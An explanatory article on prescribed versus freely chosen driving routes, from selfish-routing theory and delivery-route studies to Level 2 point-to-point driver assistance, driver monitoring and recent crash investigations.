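| A traffic authority's order | Police or a traffic control centre | Officers and barriers at the junction | A fine, or a forced return | Residents, emergency vehicles |

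An employer usually prescribes one route or order of stops, while the law more often forbids certain roads. Suppose a lorry has to take a flammable load to the airport, but motorway A runs through a tunnel where such loads are banned, and lane C has a weight limit that the lorry exceeds. Town road B is then the only lawful road left, although no official has told the driver to take it. Route-planning software can handle such bans by removing the forbidden roads from the map before it searches for a route.

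Orders from a traffic authority tend to last only a short time. Police might send everyone around a crash for an hour or two, until the road reopens. Assigning individual commuters to particular roads every morning would go much further. So far, this idea exists largely in mathematical models, which provide the main argument for binding routes.

### Why free choice can slow everyone down

In 1952 the traffic researcher John Wardrop described two ways traffic can spread over a road network. In a user equilibrium, no driver can arrive sooner by changing routes, so all the routes in use between two places take equally long. In a system optimum, the average journey time is as short as possible. The two conditions differ because drivers do not bear the delay they cause others. Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses (2004), in *Selfish Routing in Capacitated Networks*, expect real city traffic to be closer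 to the user equilibrium.

A simple example, separate from the airport trip, shows how large the difference can be. Every morning, 1,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city. The ring road always takes 30 minutes. The bridge road takes 30 × (users ÷ 1,000) minutes, so each extra car makes the trip longer.

| Drivers on the bridge road | Time on the bridge road | Time on the ring road | Average for all 1,000 |
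|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes (nobody uses it) | 30 minutes |
| 750 | 22.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 24.4 minutes |
| 667 | 20 minutes | 30 minutes | 23.3 minutes |
| 500 | 15 minutes | 30 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| 250 | 7.5 minutes | 30 minutes | 24.4 minutes |

If drivers choose freely, the result is the one in the top row. With 900 cars on it, the bridge road takes 27 minutes, so anyone on the ring road saves time by switching. Drivers keep switching until nearly everyone is on the bridge road and it is as slow as the ring road.

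The even split gives the lowest total travel time. If *x* drivers use the bridge road, all 1,000 together spend 30 × (1,000 − *x*) + 0.03*x*² minutes on the road, which is lowest when *x* is 500. Each car on the bridge road adds 0.03 minutes, or about two seconds, to the trip of everyone else there. At the even split, a driver on the bridge road spends 15 minutes and adds a total of 15 minutes to the others' trips. Together that is 30 minutes, the same as the driver would spend on the ring road, so moving one more car in either direction saves no time.

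The split does not hold by itself, however. A driver on the ring road spends 30 minutes and knows that the bridge road takes 15. Switching would save this driver almost 15 minutes and delay each driver already on the bridge road by two seconds. The other 499 people on the ring road have the same reason to switch, and if they all do, everyone's trip takes 30 minutes again. Something has to keep them on the ring road, and a binding route could do that.

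*How Bad Is Selfish Routing?* (Roughgarden and Tardos, 2002) proved that, under certain assumptions, total travel time when drivers choose their own routes is at most 4/3 of the lowest possible total. Under those assumptions, assigning routes can therefore cut total travel time by at most a quarter. The two-road example reaches this limit exactly, since 30 ÷ 22.5 = 4/3.

Those assumptions are strict. The travel time on each road must be a linear function of its traffic, that is, a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the number of users. Every driver must make up a negligible share of the traffic, know the travel times exactly and take the fastest route. The number of trips is fixed, so congestion doesn't stop anyone from travelling, and no road has a hard capacity limit.

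Linearity matters most here, because real roads often flow well up to a point and then jam. Suppose the bridge road takes 30 × (users ÷ 1,000)¹⁰ minutes. If drivers choose freely, the trip still takes everyone 30 minutes. But if an authority sends about 213 drivers round the ring road, the other 787 cross in under 3 minutes, and the average drops to about 8.5. Roughgarden and Tardos show that with steep enough curves the ratio has no upper limit. For roads that never get faster as traffic grows, they prove only that free choice takes no more total travel time than the best possible routing of twice as many cars.

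Sometimes banning traffic from a single street is enough to shorten everyone's trip. Roughgarden and Tardos describe a paradox that Dietrich Braess discovered in 1968, which can be applied to the same 1,000 drivers. Two routes lead to the city, each with a wide stretch that always takes 30 minutes and a narrow stretch that takes 30 × (users ÷ 1,000) minutes. The narrow stretch comes first on the northern route and last on the southern one. Half the drivers take each route and arrive after 15 + 30 = 45 minutes. Then the city opens a short link that lets drivers combine the two narrow stretches. Everyone uses it, and the trip now takes 30 + 30 = 60 minutes. No driver can save time by switching back to a wide stretch, because that also takes 30 minutes. Closing the link to all traffic would save every driver 15 minutes without singling anyone out.

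### When some drivers refuse

A planner may not need every driver to obey. If half of the 500 people sent to the ring road take the bridge road anyway, the average trip takes 24.4 minutes, which still achieves three quarters of the possible saving. A planner who expects half of all drivers to refuse could tell all 1,000 to take the ring road. About 500 would go, and the average would return to 22.5 minutes. But the drivers who obeyed would spend 30 minutes each, while those who refused would spend 15.

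*Route Recommendations for Traffic Management Under Learned Partial Driver Compliance* (2025) tests a similar idea in simulation, with a system that learns how likely drivers are to follow its recommendations. Travel time was within 2 per cent of the result under perfect obedience, and every recommendation strategy clearly beat letting drivers choose freely. Learning the drivers' habits added little, since a system that assumed perfect obedience did only 0.2 per cent worse on this network. The researchers expect a larger advantage on more complex networks but have not yet shown it. If the simulation reflects real traffic, well-designed advisory routes could provide most of the benefit of binding ones, which weakens the case for making routes compulsory.

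*Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026) models travellers who either accept the recommended route or take a familiar default. To find out who will comply, the planner has to recommend a route other than the default to some travellers. A driver whose default is the bridge road would take it anyway, so the planner learns about her compliance only by recommending another route, such as the ring road.

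### Who gets the slow road

The even split gives 500 people a 15-minute trip and the other 500 a 30-minute trip, regardless of their circumstances. Nobody is worse off than under free choice, when everyone spent 30 minutes, but only because the ring road takes no longer than that. If it took 31 minutes, free choice would still put everyone on the bridge road at 30. The split with the lowest average time would send about 483 drivers round the ring road, which would add a minute to each of their trips and reduce the average to about 23 minutes.

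Those 483 drivers could object that the authority makes them lose time so that other people can save it. One answer is that under free choice every driver delays the others without asking, so nobody is entitled to the free-choice trip. That justifies asking all drivers to give something up, but it does not explain why these 483 should do so.

An authority can reduce the problem by limiting individual detours. Suppose it never assigns a route that takes more than one and a half times as long as the fastest one in use. With the ring road at 30 minutes, the bridge road must then take at least 20, so 667 drivers may use it. The average trip takes 23.3 minutes, less than a minute longer than without the limit. Rotation reduces the problem further. If the two halves swap roads every day, each person averages 22.5 minutes over two days. But a quick trip tomorrow doesn't help a driver who is late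 for an interview today, and someone who visits the city only once, on a ring-road day, never gets a turn on the bridge road. Drivers assigned to the ring road are also still tempted to take the bridge road, so rotation still needs enforcement.

A toll can replace the order. With time valued at 0.30 euro a minute, a toll of 4.50 euros makes the 15-minute trip on the bridge road equivalent to the 30-minute trip on the ring road, so nobody has a reason to switch. Each driver's time and toll together are still worth 30 minutes, as under free choice, so the only gain is the 2,250 euros that the authority collects. If it divides the money equally among all 1,000 drivers, each receives 2.25 euros, worth 7.5 minutes, and everyone has the equivalent of a 22.5-minute trip. The result is the same if each bridge driver instead pays 2.25 euros directly to a different ring road driver, but the authority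 then has to know which road each driver actually took.

These sums assume that everyone values time equally. A driver who values it at 1 euro a minute gets 15 euros' worth of time for a toll of 4.50 euros, so better-off drivers will tend to pay for the fast road. For people who make the same trip daily, rotation with a limit on detours seems easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on income.

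Employers face a milder form of this objection because couriers on an hourly wage are paid for the extra time a slow road takes. But couriers paid by the delivery lose that time, much as commuters do.

### ORION and the order of deliveries

UPS, the American parcel company, uses binding routes on a large scale. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017), written entirely by UPS employees, describes the company's system, ORION. It sets the order in which about 55,000 drivers in the United States each make their 140 to 160 stops a day. The order of stops is a strategic decision in Michon's sense, and drivers used to make much of it themselves. From the 1970s, UPS engineers drew a "base route" through each area, which drivers followed roughly. Not every street had a parcel every day, so UPS taught drivers to use their judgement to adjust the route.

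ORION can't plan a route properly until the van is full, because it doesn't have the complete list of addresses before then. The driver leaves immediately afterwards. The company estimates that one idle minute per driver per day costs 15 million dollars a year, so ORION recalculates every van's route from scratch once a minute during the four hours of loading.

The first version looked for the cheapest order of stops that met the promised delivery times. A UPS team followed its routes by car and concluded that drivers could not use them. The order changed from day to day and did not account for how loaders had packed the van, so drivers would have had to search for parcels. It also put business deliveries near the end of the day, when drivers were supposed to collect parcels from those same businesses. The map showed some customers in the wrong place.

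Holland and colleagues then spent months building good routes by hand to find out what made them good, and put the base route back in. The revised method adds up several costs and looks for a low total:

cost of the route = travel + waiting + penalties for lateness + penalties for unusual positions

The last term keeps each customer near a familiar place in the order. If a shop is normally between the third and the tenth stop, ORION can still make it the twelfth, but only when the saving exceeds the penalty. The method also penalizes left turns and zigzagging across busy streets, because both raise the risk of a crash.

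Every driver takes two simulated ORION rides before UPS requires them to follow the optimised routes. Devices in the van and in the driver's hand record the van's route, where it parked and where each delivery took place. Holland and colleagues discuss using these records to correct the map, but the records would also show when a driver left the planned route. Their article mentions no penalty for doing so. According to Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs*, the company still encourages drivers to use their own judgement, partly because one algorithm has to serve very different places.

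ORION cost about 295 million dollars and had saved 320 million by the end of 2015. UPS expected it to save 300 to 400 million a year once all its American drivers used it. A finance group outside the project, but still within UPS, checked the estimates. Holland and colleagues acknowledge that ORION misses things a person would easily notice and that some drivers can do better. UPS has since announced a version that recalculates routes during the day as traffic and orders change. Drivers should then have one less good reason to deviate, since a route planned only in the morning can't account for an afternoon traffic jam.

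### How far drivers depart from the plan

In 2021 Amazon and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran a public competition about the knowledge that experienced drivers bring to their routes. Competitors had to predict the order in which good drivers visited their stops. *2021 Amazon Last Mile Routing Research Challenge* (Merchán, Arora and colleagues, 2022) describes the data, which cover 9,184 routes that Amazon drivers completed in 2018 in five American metropolitan areas. The data include the order each driver followed but not the order Amazon's software had proposed, so researchers cannot use them to measure how often drivers disobeyed the software.

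In *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing*, the winning entry, Cook, Held and Helsgaun (2021) computed the quickest possible order of stops for 1,107 high-quality routes. The drivers' routes took 12.9 per cent longer on average, or about 23 minutes of extra travel time.

The drivers' routes differed from the quickest ones mainly in their large-scale pattern. Amazon divides its delivery areas into small zones, and drivers usually finished one zone before starting the next. The competition scored predictions from 0 for a perfect match with the driver's route to about 0.92 for a random order. The quickest order scored 0.070, and requiring it to finish one zone at a time lowered the score to 0.049. When Cook and colleagues also imposed the driver's order of zones, the score fell to about 0.005, so the drivers and the algorithm largely agreed on the order of stops within zones. Cook and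 colleagues think the large-scale pattern probably comes from Amazon's software and the local changes from the drivers, in which case much of the 12.9 per cent is due to drivers following the software. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) finds the same grouping by zone in these data and uses it to predict routes better than a model of travel costs alone.

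Studies with access to real route plans report that drivers often deviate from them. *Learning from route plan deviations in last mile delivery*, in Supply Chain Management Review, describes a year of deliveries by a soft-drinks company in Mexico and the United States. Three out of four deliveries did not follow the planned sequence. Such a share can overstate how much drivers depart from the plan, depending on how deviations are counted. If a driver serves the last of ten customers first, all ten change position, although nine remain in the planned order. Konovalenko and Iversen have since published planned and actual sequences from a logistics company in two countries (*Last-mile delivery route deviations dataset*, 2024), so others can test different ways of counting.

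Deviations also follow patterns. In *Predicting Last-Mile Delivery Route Deviations Using Machine Learning*, Konovalenko, Hvattum and Iversen (2025) trained neural networks on more than 20,000 past routes and report predictions 19 per cent more accurate than those of existing methods. A company could use such predictions to plan routes that drivers will accept, or to decide which drivers to watch.

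It is harder to say whether deviations from the planned route are mistakes. Mo, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Drivers' Route Trajectories in Last-Mile Delivery*, attribute them to what drivers know about roads, kerbs and when customers are at home, and suggest that an experienced driver's order of stops may be better than the shortest route. However, Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, found that couriers in Shanghai tended to choose the nearest next stop even when it lengthened the whole route, especially in the rush hour and with many parcels left. They compared the couriers' routes across 1.4 million deliveries with the quickest order of stops, based on predicted travel times. The couriers' routes had a predicted travel time 54 per cent above the optimum in the median case and 91 per cent above it on average.

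The actual trips took longer still, with a median of 51 per cent more time than predicted for the same route. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul infer that couriers had no better information about traffic than the algorithm, but overly optimistic predictions would produce the same gap. They also do not know what navigation tools the couriers used, so the couriers may never have seen the optimum from which they "deviated". A delivery sequence based on travel time alone also does not account for whether the customer is at home.

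Their more useful finding is that deviating from the plan hurt performance more when couriers were inexperienced. Earlier work they cite found that drivers with more experience or local knowledge delivered faster. A firm could reasonably have new couriers stay close to the plan and let experienced ones reorder their stops.

### Monitoring by firms and customers

Delivery work leaves a detailed record that customers, as well as supervisors, now see. *When Data Becomes Judgment* (2026) studies food delivery platforms, where customers judge couriers by a map, an estimated arrival time and a trace of the route. Their complaints and ratings affect a courier's income, later orders and job security, so customers can enforce the prescribed route without knowing what it is. A courier who goes round a locked gate may look on the map like someone running a private errand, and can get a complaint or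 a low rating even if the platform would have accepted the detour. Couriers respond by choosing orders selectively and adjusting their routes to protect their performance figures.

Firms can also monitor the result and let drivers choose the route. *Don't Fake It If You Can't Make It* (2026) examines misconduct at a delivery company with more than 2,000 delivery centres, whose agents choose the order of their stops and the way between them. They report each attempt through an app and return undelivered parcels in the evening. The weakness of this arrangement is that agents can file false reports. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul cite a 2024 study of delivery agents who recorded failed deliveries that they had never attempted, more often when the customer seemed unlikely to complain. A prescribed route with satellite tracking would expose some of these false reports by showing that the van never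 stopped at the address. This is a good reason to check whether the van arrived, but not to check which road it took.

### Rules for the navigation provider

A government can also regulate the company behind the navigation software and leave the driver free. France does this through article L. 1115-8-1 of its transport code and a decree of August 2022. In a parliamentary question, a member of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, listed the duties of these services:

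- to show the traffic restrictions of low-emission zones;
- to take account of all restrictions on heavy lorries;
- to rank the suggested routes by their environmental impact, greenhouse gases in particular;
- not to promote car use, or the mass use of secondary roads to relieve roads meant for heavy traffic.

Under Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022), providers must give figures for greenhouse gases and air pollutants with each suggested route, and the calculation methods are public.

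The duty concerning secondary roads addresses a harm that the example of the 1,000 drivers leaves out. When motorway A jams, software that minimises each user's travel time may send hundreds of cars down lane C without accounting for the people who live there. The French rule prohibits the provider from diverting traffic onto the lane on a mass scale, but an individual driver who knows the lane can still take it.

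The other duties change what the driver sees. A driver can ignore the emissions ranking without breaking any rule, but can't legally drive a banned car into a low-emission zone, because that restriction binds drivers directly. Providers can only display restrictions they know about, and many exist only on paper or on a roadside sign. The draft *Décret relatif à la numérisation des données et informations de circulation*, from France's Ministère de l'aménagement du territoire et de la décentralisation, would designate the bodies that must make traffic and road-safety information available digitally.

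### Driving without choosing the road

Suppose a courier is making the airport trip, and her employer requires her to take lane C to avoid the toll. She still does the whole dynamic driving task, including making room for oncoming tractors. But she may not take town road B to avoid the tractors, or stop at the friend's house on the way.

If the lane is flooded, the courier has to stop, because being told to use a road does not make it safe to drive into water. The planner can compare every van and every order, but only the courier can see the water, so a binding route works better when she can report what she sees and get a new route quickly. UPS built a version of this for its field staff, who could press a key to send a route and a question about it to the company's analysts. Without this, the courier can still turn round and take the town road, but she may have to justify the detour afterwards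 to someone who has only seen it on a map.

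## A car that drives the route while the driver supervises

With point-to-point assistance, the driver enters a destination, and the car steers, brakes, changes lanes and turns at junctions on the way there. The system remains at Level 2 because the driver must watch the road throughout and correct the car at once when it makes a mistake.

### From keeping a distance to covering the trip

Adaptive cruise control, the standard Level 1 feature, measures the gap to the car ahead and adjusts the speed to maintain it. The target is usually a time. At 108 km/h a car covers 30 metres a second, so a gap of two seconds is 60 metres. A very simple controller could work out the acceleration like this:

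acceleration = 0.1 × (actual gap − target gap) + 0.5 × (speed of the car ahead − own speed)

If the gap has shrunk to 50 metres and the car ahead is 2 metres a second slower, the result is −1 − 1 = −2 metres per second squared, which is moderate braking. Stationary cars are harder to handle than slow ones because radar also picks up signs, bridges and parked cars. Designers have often made cruise control ignore objects that do not move, so that the car does not brake for every gantry.

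Lane centring uses a camera to find the painted lines, estimates the car's distance from the middle of the lane and its angle to the lane, and steers to reduce both. At 30 metres a second, a car pointing one degree off course moves half a metre sideways every second. Cruise control and lane centring together make a Level 2 system.

Mercedes-Benz sells these functions in steps. MB.Drive Assist adds lane centring to the standard distance control and changes lanes when the driver taps the indicator lever. The driver still decides when to change lanes and makes every turn. MB.Drive Assist Pro takes over these tactical decisions and covers the trip from point to point, even in dense city traffic. To do this, it needs to know the route. According to Edmunds, an American car-review site, the driver has to set a destination before the car takes control.

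The driver still decides where to go, and navigation software still proposes the route. But when the software changes the route, a car with point-to-point assistance can follow the new directions itself, whereas in manual driving they only appear on a screen. A driver who misses a notice about lane C might therefore find the car already leaving the motorway.

### How the car gets past a bus

Suppose the car comes up behind a bus at a stop on town road B. Its software repeats the same loop many times a second. In the first step, the sensors locate the bus, the lane and the people on the pavement. Mercedes-Benz's *MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO* lists 10 cameras, five radar sensors and 12 ultrasonic sensors. Tesla relies on cameras, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*.

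The software next predicts what everyone nearby will do. It might give the bus a 30 per cent chance of pulling out in the next few seconds. The planner then compares several paths that follow the chosen route and gives each penalty points for danger, delay and discomfort. Waiting might carry a penalty of 10 points, while overtaking carries none if the bus stays and 60 if it pulls out. The expected penalty for overtaking is 0.3 × 60 = 18, so the car waits. If the chance of the bus pulling out drops to 10 per cent, the expected penalty falls to 6 and the car overtakes.

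Engineers no longer set all such numbers by hand, because neural networks can learn much of this behaviour from recorded driving. UA.News' *Mercedes-Benz to launch urban driver assistance system in 2027* reports that the Mercedes runs on Nvidia software combining AI with a deterministic safety layer. This layer always gives the same output for the same input, which makes it easier to test.

The last step turns the chosen path into steering, braking and acceleration. The sensors measure the result, and the loop starts again.

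A separate process monitors the driver. In Tesla's European version, a driver who looks away gets a series of alerts. According to The Next Web (2026), if the driver ignores them, the driving system switches off and returns the steering to the driver. If the driver still doesn't respond, it is designed to bring the car to a controlled stop.

Drivers can also step in. In some cars, turning the wheel switches lane centring off. In the Mercedes, the driver can steer at any time and the assistance stays on, according to MotorBox's *Guida a mani libere?*. In *I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*, Bierenkoven describes how the Mercedes kept close to the oncoming lane on a street with parked cars on both sides. He nudged the wheel once, and the car moved over and stayed there.

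### Tesla and Mercedes at the end of 2026

Tesla sells its system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States. In Europe, Tesla renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in October 2026 because Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved the system in April after more than 18 months of tests. RDW classes it as driver assistance and states that the car is not self-driving. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must be able to grab it immediately, and sensors check where the drivers are looking.

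According to Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, earlier systems either required hands on the wheel or allowed hands-off driving only on motorways. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, objected to the change. Its *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026) argues that the new system appears to go beyond even the planned amendments to UN Regulation 171, the international rules for this kind of assistance.

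RDW has since approved a stricter version. UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring* reports that the system now warns drivers sooner and that they must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Tesla has also lowered the maximum amount by which drivers can set the car to exceed the speed limit from 50 per cent to 10, so the highest setting on a 50 km/h street is now 55 km/h instead of 75.

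By late November, 12 EU countries had approved Tesla's system, although Italian customers had no firm starting date (Cook, *Tesla's driver-assist system wins provisional approval ahead of EU-wide vote*). A vote on EU-wide approval could take place on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, with 65 per cent of the population, and a rejection would end the Dutch approval and the national approvals based on it after six months (TechCentral.ie, *Tesla’s Christmas wish*). The European Commission wanted further safety changes first (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*).

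Mercedes-Benz offers its system in China and plans to introduce it in Germany and the United States in the first half of 2027. According to dpa-AFX's *Mercedes-Benz Introduces MB.DRIVE ASSIST PRO To Make City Driving Easier From 2027* (2026), selected customers were due to get early access in California in December 2026 and in Stuttgart and Munich from the end of the year.

Reports disagree about whether drivers using Mercedes's new driving assistant may take their hands off the wheel. In May, electrive's *New driving assistant from Mercedes available in Germany from late 2026* (2026) said they could do so briefly. In November, DeMattia wrote in *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* that hands must stay on the wheel. He also describes a separate feature, Hands-Free Highway Assist, for approved American motorways at up to 85 mph (137 km/h). The November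 account is more recent, but it concerns the American version, and the German rule may differ.

| | Tesla in Europe | Tesla in the United States | MB.Drive Assist Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | Approved in 12 EU countries | On sale by subscription | On sale in China; early access elsewhere, general launch in 2027 |
| Hands | May leave the wheel up to 130 km/h | May leave the wheel at any speed | On the wheel in the American version |
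| Eyes | On the road | On the road | On the road |
| Classification | Driver assistance, Level 2 | Level 2 | Level 2 |

The two Tesla columns describe different products. RDW warns that the European and American software versions are not comparable, so results from one do not automatically apply to the other. In Europe, an authority tests such a system before drivers can use it, whereas in the United States, manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks afterwards.

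### Why the whole trip can still be Level 2

Bierenkoven's test covered a 45-minute loop through San Francisco, with a company engineer in the passenger seat. The car dealt with a double-parked lorry and a scooter rider who shot out in front of it. Bierenkoven had to take over at a junction with roadworks.

The car drove nearly all of the distance, but J3016 sets the level by who is supposed to watch the road and respond when the system cannot. Mercedes-Benz and Tesla leave that to the driver, so their systems are at Level 2 no matter how rarely they need help. The press sometimes writes "Level 2+" or "Level 2++" for systems that cover the whole trip. J3016 has no such levels, and the driver has the same duties as with any other Level 2 system.

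The classification also makes sense for safety. Suppose a system needs correcting once in 100 trips, on average. A commuter who makes two trips a day would have to correct it about once every 50 working days. She can't tell in advance which trip will need her, so she has to watch on every trip.

### From acting to watching

People are poor at watching for rare events. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move round a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour, a decline psychologists call a vigilance decrement. Supervising a car on a motorway is more interesting than watching a dial, but a good driving system makes mistakes far less often than Mackworth's pointer made double jumps.

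Complacency develops more slowly, as people learn that the system usually copes and check it less. *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (Reagan et al., 2021) followed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts, ten of whom drove a Volvo with lane centring. The researchers were from MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. After a month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the beginning. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate, but the study recorded ordinary trips, and the change appeared within weeks.

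Driver complacency can cancel out the benefit of a better system. For example, a system might make 1,000 mistakes in 100,000 km. The driver sees a mistake every 100 km, stays alert and misses only one in 1,000, so one mistake gets through. An improved version might make only 100 mistakes over the same distance, but its driver has come to trust it and misses one in 50, so two get through. These figures are invented, and a real improvement could just as well outweigh the loss of attention, but a developer cannot prove that a Level 2 system is safer by counting only the software's mistakes.

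A driver who has stopped paying attention also needs time to understand the situation again. Yousif Al-Ani, an engineer at the British vehicle assessor Thatcham Research, told WardsAuto that "coming back into the loop after long periods of reduced engagement is difficult". His opinion is based on tests of Tesla's American system. On the other hand, Bierenkoven felt much less mentally tired after his loop than after driving the same streets himself, and a less tired driver might watch better. One demonstration drive is not enough to show which effect is larger.

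Mode confusion is a different problem, in which the driver believes the car is in one state when it is in another. An American Mercedes with both features could let the driver take their hands off the wheel on the motorway but require them back on it after the exit. A driver used to a Mercedes, where the assistance continues after a nudge of the wheel, may also let go too soon in a car where the same nudge has switched lane centring off.

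Product names add to the confusion. In an IIHS survey of more than 2,000 drivers, published in 2019, 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". No more than 33 per cent thought so for any of the four other names in the survey. Company statements can also confuse drivers. Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every American state, but Digital Trends reports that when Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, was asked in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using Full Self-Driving, he said it depended on the surrounding traffic.

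### A closed lane on motorway A

On the airport trip, the car is driving itself along motorway A at 108 km/h in the right-hand lane. Roadworks closed that lane an hour ago, and the map does not show the closure yet. A lorry in the next lane hides the warning signs, so the cones come into view only 150 metres ahead. The car does not recognise that they mark a closed lane.

The driver has to notice the cones and also that the car is not responding to them, since its indicator is off and its speed is steady. Unlike someone driving manually, she has to guess what the car is about to do, and it gets closer to the cones while she waits to find out. The table uses an assumed reaction time of 1.5 seconds, followed by braking at 6 metres per second squared.

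| What the driver does | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the cones and reacts at once | 45 metres | Stops 30 metres before the cones |
| Sees them but waits one second for the car to act | 75 metres | Stops just at the cones |
| Looks at the screen for two seconds, then sees them | 105 metres | Reaches the cones at 68 km/h |

The driver in the middle row watched the road the whole time but still used up her entire margin waiting to see whether the car would react. The safe habit is to intervene as soon as the car should have reacted, even though some of these overrides will prove unnecessary. Drivers cannot rely on a Level 2 system to warn them, because it may not have detected the problem.

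Changing lanes may be a better response than braking. If the lane to the left is free behind the lorry, she can slow down, check the mirror and move over. She then has to look at the display to see whether the car is still steering. Old and temporary lane markings often overlap at roadworks, so it would be better for her to drive this stretch herself. The works may also have closed the airport exit, in which case she needs a new route. Within about a minute she has worked on all three of Michon's layers, after perhaps 20 minutes of working on none.

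Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove past the cones and flares that closed four lanes of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, but they had not confirmed that the system was active.

### How the car checks that somebody is watching

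The oldest method uses a torque sensor to measure the small pushes and pulls of a hand on the steering wheel, and the car issues a warning if the sensor detects none for a while. The sensor can miss a hand that rests still, and a weight hung on the wheel can register as a hand. A capacitive wheel detects touch instead. J.D. Power notes that drivers of the Mercedes CLA therefore do not need to jiggle the wheel to show they are holding it. Neither method detects whether the driver is looking at the road.

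For that, the car needs a camera pointed at the driver's face. Software estimates the direction of the head and eyes and times each glance away from the road. Tesla has used a cabin camera as its main check since 2024, but its owner's manual, as Digital Trends reports, says the camera check will not work in these conditions:

- something covers the camera;
- the light is poor;
- sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes.

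A video filmed in July 2026 shows a driver in large sunglasses, apparently asleep at about 100 km/h on a Canadian highway, with two children in the car. Owners have reportedly used plastic doll heads to fool the camera that monitors the driver. Even a perfect gaze tracker would measure only where the eyes point, and a driver can look straight at a row of cones while thinking about something else.

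Trials suggest that warnings change what drivers do, though not always in the intended way. In a 2024 IIHS study, 14 people new to Tesla's Autopilot drove about 12,000 miles with it over a month. They triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. In roughly half of these, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but had not moved it enough for the torque sensor to register. Drivers usually responded within seconds, and they let fewer warnings escalate as the weeks passed. But they also did things other than driving more often around the time of the warnings. This suggests that they had learned how much attention the system required and gave it about that much. The system mainly checked the wheel, so drivers might have behaved differently if a camera had monitored them.

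In 2024, the IIHS rated the safeguards of 14 partial automation systems, including driver monitoring, alerts and emergency procedures. It rated one system acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. These ratings assess design and do not measure crashes.

RDW puts more trust in monitoring. In April, it claimed that strict monitoring of the driver makes Tesla's system safer than other driver assistance systems. Its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, published in June, makes the weaker claim that the system is "at least as safe", which is easier to defend.

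### Two fatal crashes with BlueCruise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates serious transport accidents in the United States. NTSB (2026) examined two crashes of Ford Mustang Mach-E cars whose drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free motorway system.

At about 9.50 in the evening on 24 February 2024, one of the cars hit a Honda that had stopped on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. Another motorist told investigators that the Honda's tail lights and hazard lights were not working, according to Newsday. Eight days later, at about 3.20 in the morning, the other Ford hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia, killing both of their drivers. This crash happened in a work zone, according to Collision Repair Mag. Neither the driver nor the system braked or steered in the moments before impact in either crash.

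Other drivers had just avoided the same obstacles. According to NTSB, a witness in San Antonio had changed lanes to get round the Honda and then saw the crash in her mirror. In Philadelphia, NTSB reports, the driver ahead of the Ford swerved round the stopped vehicles but lost control and hit the barriers. An attentive driver therefore had some chance of avoiding either crash, although the Philadelphia crash was difficult to avoid even for a driver who reacted.

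The Philadelphia driver was drunk, and the NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to respond because of alcohol. A drunk driver can hit a stopped car without any automation, so the crash alone does not show that BlueCruise made things worse. But the investigators also found that she relied too much on the system and was using a phone, and that the monitoring in these cars missed glances away from the road (CNN, 2026).

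Particle.news' *NTSB Sets March 31 Hearing on Ford BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* summarises investigation files that point to two different weaknesses in monitoring. In San Antonio, the system recorded that the driver was looking at the centre screen for most of the last five seconds before the crash, but its two alerts did not get him to brake. In Philadelphia, it recorded the driver's eyes as on the road, although a photograph from two seconds before impact appears to show a phone. Better gaze tracking might have helped there.

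The NTSB recommended better detection of driver distraction and changes to BlueCruise to reduce excessive speeding. It also called for federal performance standards and crash-data recording rules for partial automation, which the United States lacks. Without such recording rules, a manufacturer may not learn that its system was on during a crash.

### Why crash rates are hard to compare

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, is conducting several investigations of Tesla's systems. One concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. The Xinhua wire report *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026) lists 2.88 million cars, 58 reports, 14 crashes and 23 injured people at the start of that investigation in October 2025. Another concerns driving in poor visibility, such as glare and dust. NHTSA extended it in March 2026 to about 3.2 million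 cars after nine crashes, one of them fatal.

The figures in the millions count cars that have the software, not cars that crashed. The crash counts are much smaller, but they are not rates, because they do not include the distance people drove with the system on. They are good evidence that a particular fault exists, but they cannot show whether assisted driving is more or less dangerous than manual driving.

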